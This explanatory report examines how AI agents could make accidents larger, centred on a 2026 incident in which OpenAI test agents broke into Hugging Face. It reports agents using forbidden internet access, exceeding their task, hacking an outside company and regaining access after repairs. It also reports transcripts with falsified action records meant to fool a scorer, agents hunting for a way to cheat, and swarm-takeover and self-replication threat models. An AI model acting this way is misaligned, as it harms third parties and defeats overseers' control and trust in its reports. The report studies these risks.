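The attack was an accident because nobody at OpenAI intended it, although the agents recognised that it was outside their task. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

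The dates below come mainly from OpenAI.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Around this date, an OpenAI team notices an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the agents' messages, but they decide not to stop the test |
| 4–5 July | Heavy use by the agents crashes the software store, and OpenAI takes it offline |
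| 7 July | Tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which then cuts them off |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems starts a new investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and begins to contain them |

Six days after the attack ended, OpenAI received the alert that led it to the cause. Hugging Face had ended the attack by cutting off access, but activity had dropped a day earlier, when a large share of the agents stopped running at the same time. These included every agent that Wijk and colleagues identified as a central coordinator. Wijk and colleagues do not know why the agents stopped.

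The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, gained administrator-level access to parts of its systems and downloaded four private code repositories and some private test data. The company rebuilt the affected machines and found no sign that the agents had altered public models or datasets, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. The harm was tiny compared with the billions of dollars lost in the CrowdStrike outage. But the agents could also have changed Hugging Face's private source code, so the damage was small partly because they were looking for something else.

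### How agents could weaken the limits

Agents could make accidents larger in three ways. Many copies can act in separate systems at once, which increases an accident's reach. Agents can act faster than the staff who are supposed to stop them, which weakens the institutional limit. They may also keep acting while people try to repair the damage, or leave staff too out of practice to run a system by hand, which weakens the recovery limit. The accidents at Amazon and OpenAI provide some evidence for each of these, but they were not large accidents.

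### Can agents fail in many places at once?

Copies of the same model can behave very similarly. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 percent quickly joined in. This resembles the shared fault in Nagaraj and Lee's theory, in which agents built on one model all fail together.

However, the 533 were not a typical sample. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 700 attackers were at most 3.5 percent of the total. They were the ones that had found the message board, usually after getting stuck on an impossible task. They also shared one company's infrastructure and concentrated on a single target, so the incident is weak evidence about agents that work for unrelated firms.

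Those firms often rely on the same few models. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report by insurance specialists and AI researchers, cites an estimate that three providers account for more than 80 percent of business deployments. A defect in one provider's model could therefore reach many companies on the same day, as the faulty CrowdStrike update did. It is still conjecture that such a defect would make agents in many companies take the same harmful action. A more ordinary danger is an outage at one provider, which would idle all the agents that depend on that provider.

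Agents might also make it easier to coordinate a large attack. GovAI considers coordination across many targets the main constraint on cyberattacks against the American grid. The agents at OpenAI organised themselves into large projects, and one agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks but gave the others useful information. But the agents also duplicated work and got into conflicts, and by 13 July they had not found the general method of cheating they were looking for.

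### Are agents too fast to stop?

The agents got from a single Hugging Face server to administrator access in several parts of its network in less than 13 hours. They carried out tens of thousands of actions over one weekend, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Human intruders have sometimes spread through a network in under an hour, so the speed was not new. Hugging Face cut the agents off within about two days.

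The dates suggest that OpenAI took so much longer because of lax security and negligence, not because the agents were too fast to stop. The company had warnings from late May, and in June its staff saw the message board and let the test continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the board or how significant it was. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, called the security of the test environment "extremely lax" in Hürriyet Daily News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026). Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher on an OpenAI advisory council, blamed negligence.

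Agents can also make their actions harder to see. Wijk and colleagues found false records of an agent's actions in about 7 percent of the roughly 1,300 transcripts they examined. These were small tests, and the agents' reasoning suggests that they meant to fool the automatic scorer rather than people. But staff use the same kind of record to investigate accidents. Wijk and colleagues also say that they may have missed more sophisticated cases.

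Speed matters most when nobody can undo an action. An agent can delete a database in seconds, and a person watching may not have time to stop it. In power grids, however, cascading failures were already too fast for people to stop, which is why automatic relays protect the equipment.

### Could agents get in the way of repairs?

In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) expects companies to let agents respond first when a computer system fails. He thinks the agents will fix many problems but will one day face a failure too complex for them and make it worse. Staff would then have to understand both the original fault and everything the agents had done since. They might even have to fight agents that keep trying to repair the system. This is a prediction, and Hochstein has no example of it yet.

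The events at OpenAI are the closest thing to one. The company took the damaged software store offline on 5 July, blocked the weaknesses it knew about and resumed testing two days later. Agents reached the internet again the next day through a different weakness. On 19 July, agents running on another model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. Repairs may not last if agents are still running and searching for another way in.

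OpenAI could stop its agents without interrupting any service for customers. Even so, it took until 23 July to shut down the research models involved, and it found another version still running on 29 July. A hospital or bank that ran its daily operations with agents would have a harder choice, because stopping them might also stop the service.

Staff can also lose the ability to take over. Hochstein points to Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. The autopilot had switched off when ice blocked the speed sensors, and the confused pilots stalled an aircraft that could still fly. For AI agents, the evidence is anecdotal so far. An Amazon engineer told Nolan that people rely on AI so much that they "stop reviewing the code altogether". During the Microsoft outage in November 2026, many organisations could still work on paper or by telephone,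 but they had been without email for only a day.

### Could a swarm take over the internet?

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, used the Hugging Face attack to argue for slower AI development in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic CEO warns of AI-driven botnet 'swarm' taking over the entire internet*, he wrote that in 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents could be capable of taking over the whole internet with "a persistent botnet", a network of devices that someone controls without their owners' knowledge. He wrote that such an attack could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, and more if AI became more powerful without the necessary safeguards.

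Damage of $300 billion would be 30 times the White House's estimate for NotPetya, but 3 percent of Bostrom and Cirkovic's threshold for a global catastrophe. Amodei called the scenario a worry and did not give its probability in that passage. The period he gave runs from March to September 2027, so it is too early to tell whether he was right. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026) points out that nobody has reported evidence that malicious AI activity caused the outages of November 2026, so those outages do not support him.

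Within days, Sabin (2026) reported in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* that many security experts doubt such a takeover is feasible. Misra gave one reason in CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?*. The internet consists of many separate networks, with millions of routers from different manufacturers running different software, so no single flaw would give an attacker access to all of them. The internet can also keep working when parts of it fail.

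Past botnets have been large but far from global. Mirai, which spread through cameras and routers in 2016, controlled about 600,000 devices at its peak. In March 2026 American, German and Canadian authorities disrupted four botnets that had infected more than 3 million devices between them, less than 0.1 percent of the billions of devices on the internet. But a botnet can do a lot of harm without controlling most devices. In October 2016 an attack that used Mirai made Twitter, Netflix and other large websites unreachable for hours by overwhelming a company that many of them depended on. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi told CBS News that an AI incident could likewise be a disaster without affecting the whole internet.

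John Thickstun of Cornell University raised a second objection, telling CBS News that agents would need huge numbers of advanced chips, which are scarce, and human help to get them. Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs* (2026) describes how Anthropic responded in October with experiments on smaller models. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the tasks needed to copy themselves to other machines but struggled to complete the whole process reliably, though they did spread across a simplified test network. Anthropic suggested that such a model could combine the computing power of many cheap devices.

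A rough calculation shows why running an AI model across hijacked devices would be difficult. At half a byte per parameter, a model with 30 billion parameters needs 15 gigabytes. If each device had one gigabyte to spare, 15 of them would have to share one copy and exchange data over home internet connections for every word it produced. The model would run slowly and would stop whenever one of the devices was switched off, unless others held the same part. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, saw more than a hint of "vendor exaggeration" in Anthropic's post. Zhengxiong Li of the University of Colorado Denver was more worried, because a program that ran across many devices might have no single place where anyone could shut it down.

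A takeover of the whole internet by September 2027 therefore looks unlikely. A botnet that can change its own methods seems more plausible, since ordinary botnets already infect millions of devices. But it would have to do far more damage than any earlier malware to match Amodei's figure.

### AI in grid control rooms

Grid operators have used machine learning for years to forecast demand and the output of wind and solar plants. Conventional optimisation programs then calculate every few minutes how much each power station should produce, and simpler controllers adjust the output every few seconds. Neither task needs an AI agent. Newer AI tools mostly help staff find and summarise information. In 2025, for example, California's grid operator announced a trial of a generative AI program that reads reports about planned outages. With these tools, a person still decides whether to switch a line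 or cut off customers, but a wrong forecast or poor summary can mislead that person, as other faulty information already does.

Software operates with less human control at the edges of the grid. Some battery owners use programs that forecast prices, trade electricity and charge or discharge the batteries without anyone approving each step. Other programs control thousands of home batteries or car chargers together. If many of these programs reacted to the same price at the same moment, demand could jump, much as similar trading programs can all sell at once. If 500,000 home batteries switched from charging at 5 kilowatts to discharging at 5 kilowatts, the balance between supply and demand would change by 5,000 MW, twice the generation that tripped at the start of the Iberian blackout.

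*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), a study from Germany's Fraunhofer research organisation, warns that a mistake in a decentralised grid run by AI could cause a widespread blackout. It examines agents that copy one another's trades, keep prices high without an explicit agreement, or start to communicate in unplanned ways. The study does not estimate how likely these outcomes are. Five months later, unplanned communication did appear in a test environment at OpenAI.

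### Data centres that disconnect together

AI can also endanger a grid without making any decisions, because data centres use so much electricity and can disconnect very quickly. Their computers are sensitive to changes in voltage, so when it dips, even for a fraction of a second, a site's protection can switch them to batteries and then to diesel generators. This makes sense for a single site, but a fault on one power line lowers the voltage over a wide area, so dozens of sites may disconnect at once. The grid then has too much generation, and its frequency and voltage rise.

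On 10 July 2024, a faulty power line in northern Virginia caused six voltage dips in less than a minute and a half as automatic equipment repeatedly tried to reconnect it. Some data centres had protection systems that counted the dips and switched to backup power after the third. The grid lost about 1,500 MW of demand, and staff had to reconnect much of it by hand. NERC found that grid operators had not prepared for such a large loss of demand. In May 2026 it issued a Level 3 alert about large computing loads, the highest of its three levels, which requires companies to report how they are responding to its recommended actions.

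A larger loss followed on 22 July 2026 in the area run by PJM, which supplies 67 million people between Washington and Chicago. *Massive disconnect of power roiled largest US electric grid* (McLaughlin, 2026) reports that more than 3,000 MW of demand, about 3 percent of the total, went offline. The disturbance was centred on northern Virginia, which has more data centres than anywhere else in the world. Bob Marshall, whose company Ting Labs measures voltage with home sensors, said the grid took about ten minutes to stabilise fully, whereas most disturbances end within milliseconds. Customers noticed flickering lights, but PJM reported no effect on reliability. The location suggests that data centres were responsible, but the cause was unknown that day.

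The grid lost about twice as much demand as in 2024 and kept working. A surplus of power is usually easier to handle than a shortage, but a sudden loss of demand raises the voltage, and high voltage brought down the Iberian grid. The next loss could be larger because companies are building many more data centres. Grid operators can reduce the danger by requiring data centres to stay connected through short voltage dips and to reconnect in stages.

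A software failure in data centres could also disturb several grids. If a faulty update shut down data centres in America, Europe and Asia at the same moment, the grids there would all lose demand together, even though no cascade could spread between them. No such accident is on record. A large grid's reserves would probably cover a moderate loss of demand, as they did in Virginia.

### Why many of the limits should hold

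Protective relays follow fixed settings without input from an AI model, so an agent that gives the control room bad advice cannot stop a relay from responding to a short circuit. But modern relays are small computers, and someone with access could change their settings. Unsuitable settings caused relays in India to trip a healthy line.

Software cannot increase the amount of energy or poison stored at a site. An agent that controlled a dam might open its gates at the wrong time, but it could not release more water than the reservoir held. The worst possible flood would be no larger than with a human operator, though it might become more likely.

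People can usually disconnect a system that is doing harm. In December 2015, attackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine by taking over the computers of three electricity companies. Crews drove to the substations and switched the power back on by hand within a few hours. That worked because the equipment was intact and the staff still knew how to run it without computers. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, told Hürriyet Daily News that disconnection could fail if agents rented or hijacked computers elsewhere. The agents at OpenAI used an outside company's computing service as a relay, but the models ran on OpenAI's machines, and stopping them there ended the activity.

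AI can also shorten repairs. Hugging Face used an AI model to piece together about 17,600 recorded events of the attack much faster than people could have. It had to run a Chinese model on its own computers because commercial providers' safeguards could not distinguish the investigators from attackers. Wijk and colleagues also relied on AI agents to analyse the transcripts, using around $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI, though they call these agents "often-unreliable". AI helps most when finding the fault is the hard part of a repair. It would have helped less after the CrowdStrike update, when the correction was known within hours but technicians had to visit the computers.

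OpenAI says the safeguards on its public products would have identified the attack as unsafe. This is plausible, since OpenAI had deliberately removed some of those safeguards for the test, but it is the company's own judgement after the event. The claim also does not cover how well other firms protect the agents they run themselves.

### What insurers expect

Insurers have a financial reason to estimate how large AI accidents could become. Trout and colleagues write that the upper bound on the severity of incidents "appears to be rising". They contrast a chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022 with lawsuits over deaths in 2025. These examples show that AI is now involved in more serious cases, but they don't measure the average loss per incident. Trout's employer specialises in AI insurance, so it would gain if companies bought more.

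The largest incident can grow just because people use AI more. Trout and colleagues report that business spending on the most advanced AI more than quadrupled in 2025. If the number of incidents also quadrupled, and their sizes followed a power law with a tail index of 1, the largest would typically be four times as large, even if each incident were no more dangerous than before. With an index of 0.5, it would be sixteen times as large.

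Insurers may not notice the danger in time. Most of the potential losses fall under existing policies that do not mention AI, so insurers have not priced them. In one survey, nearly half of the Lloyd's underwriters thought their customers managed AI risks adequately, but in another, only one in five businesses said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. Insurance also works best when accidents are independent, but a fault in a widely used model could lead to thousands of claims at once.

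In the worst case that Trout and colleagues describe, an AI catastrophe does about $100 billion of direct damage but costs the economy several trillion dollars. Most of the loss comes from an economic slowdown, which insurers make worse by suddenly withdrawing cover. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many insurers similarly stopped covering terrorism, which held up construction projects and grounded aircraft until governments stepped in. The total cost of an AI catastrophe is much less certain, because it depends on how badly the economy reacts. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses from failures at AI model providers for now, so businesses or governments would have to bear them.
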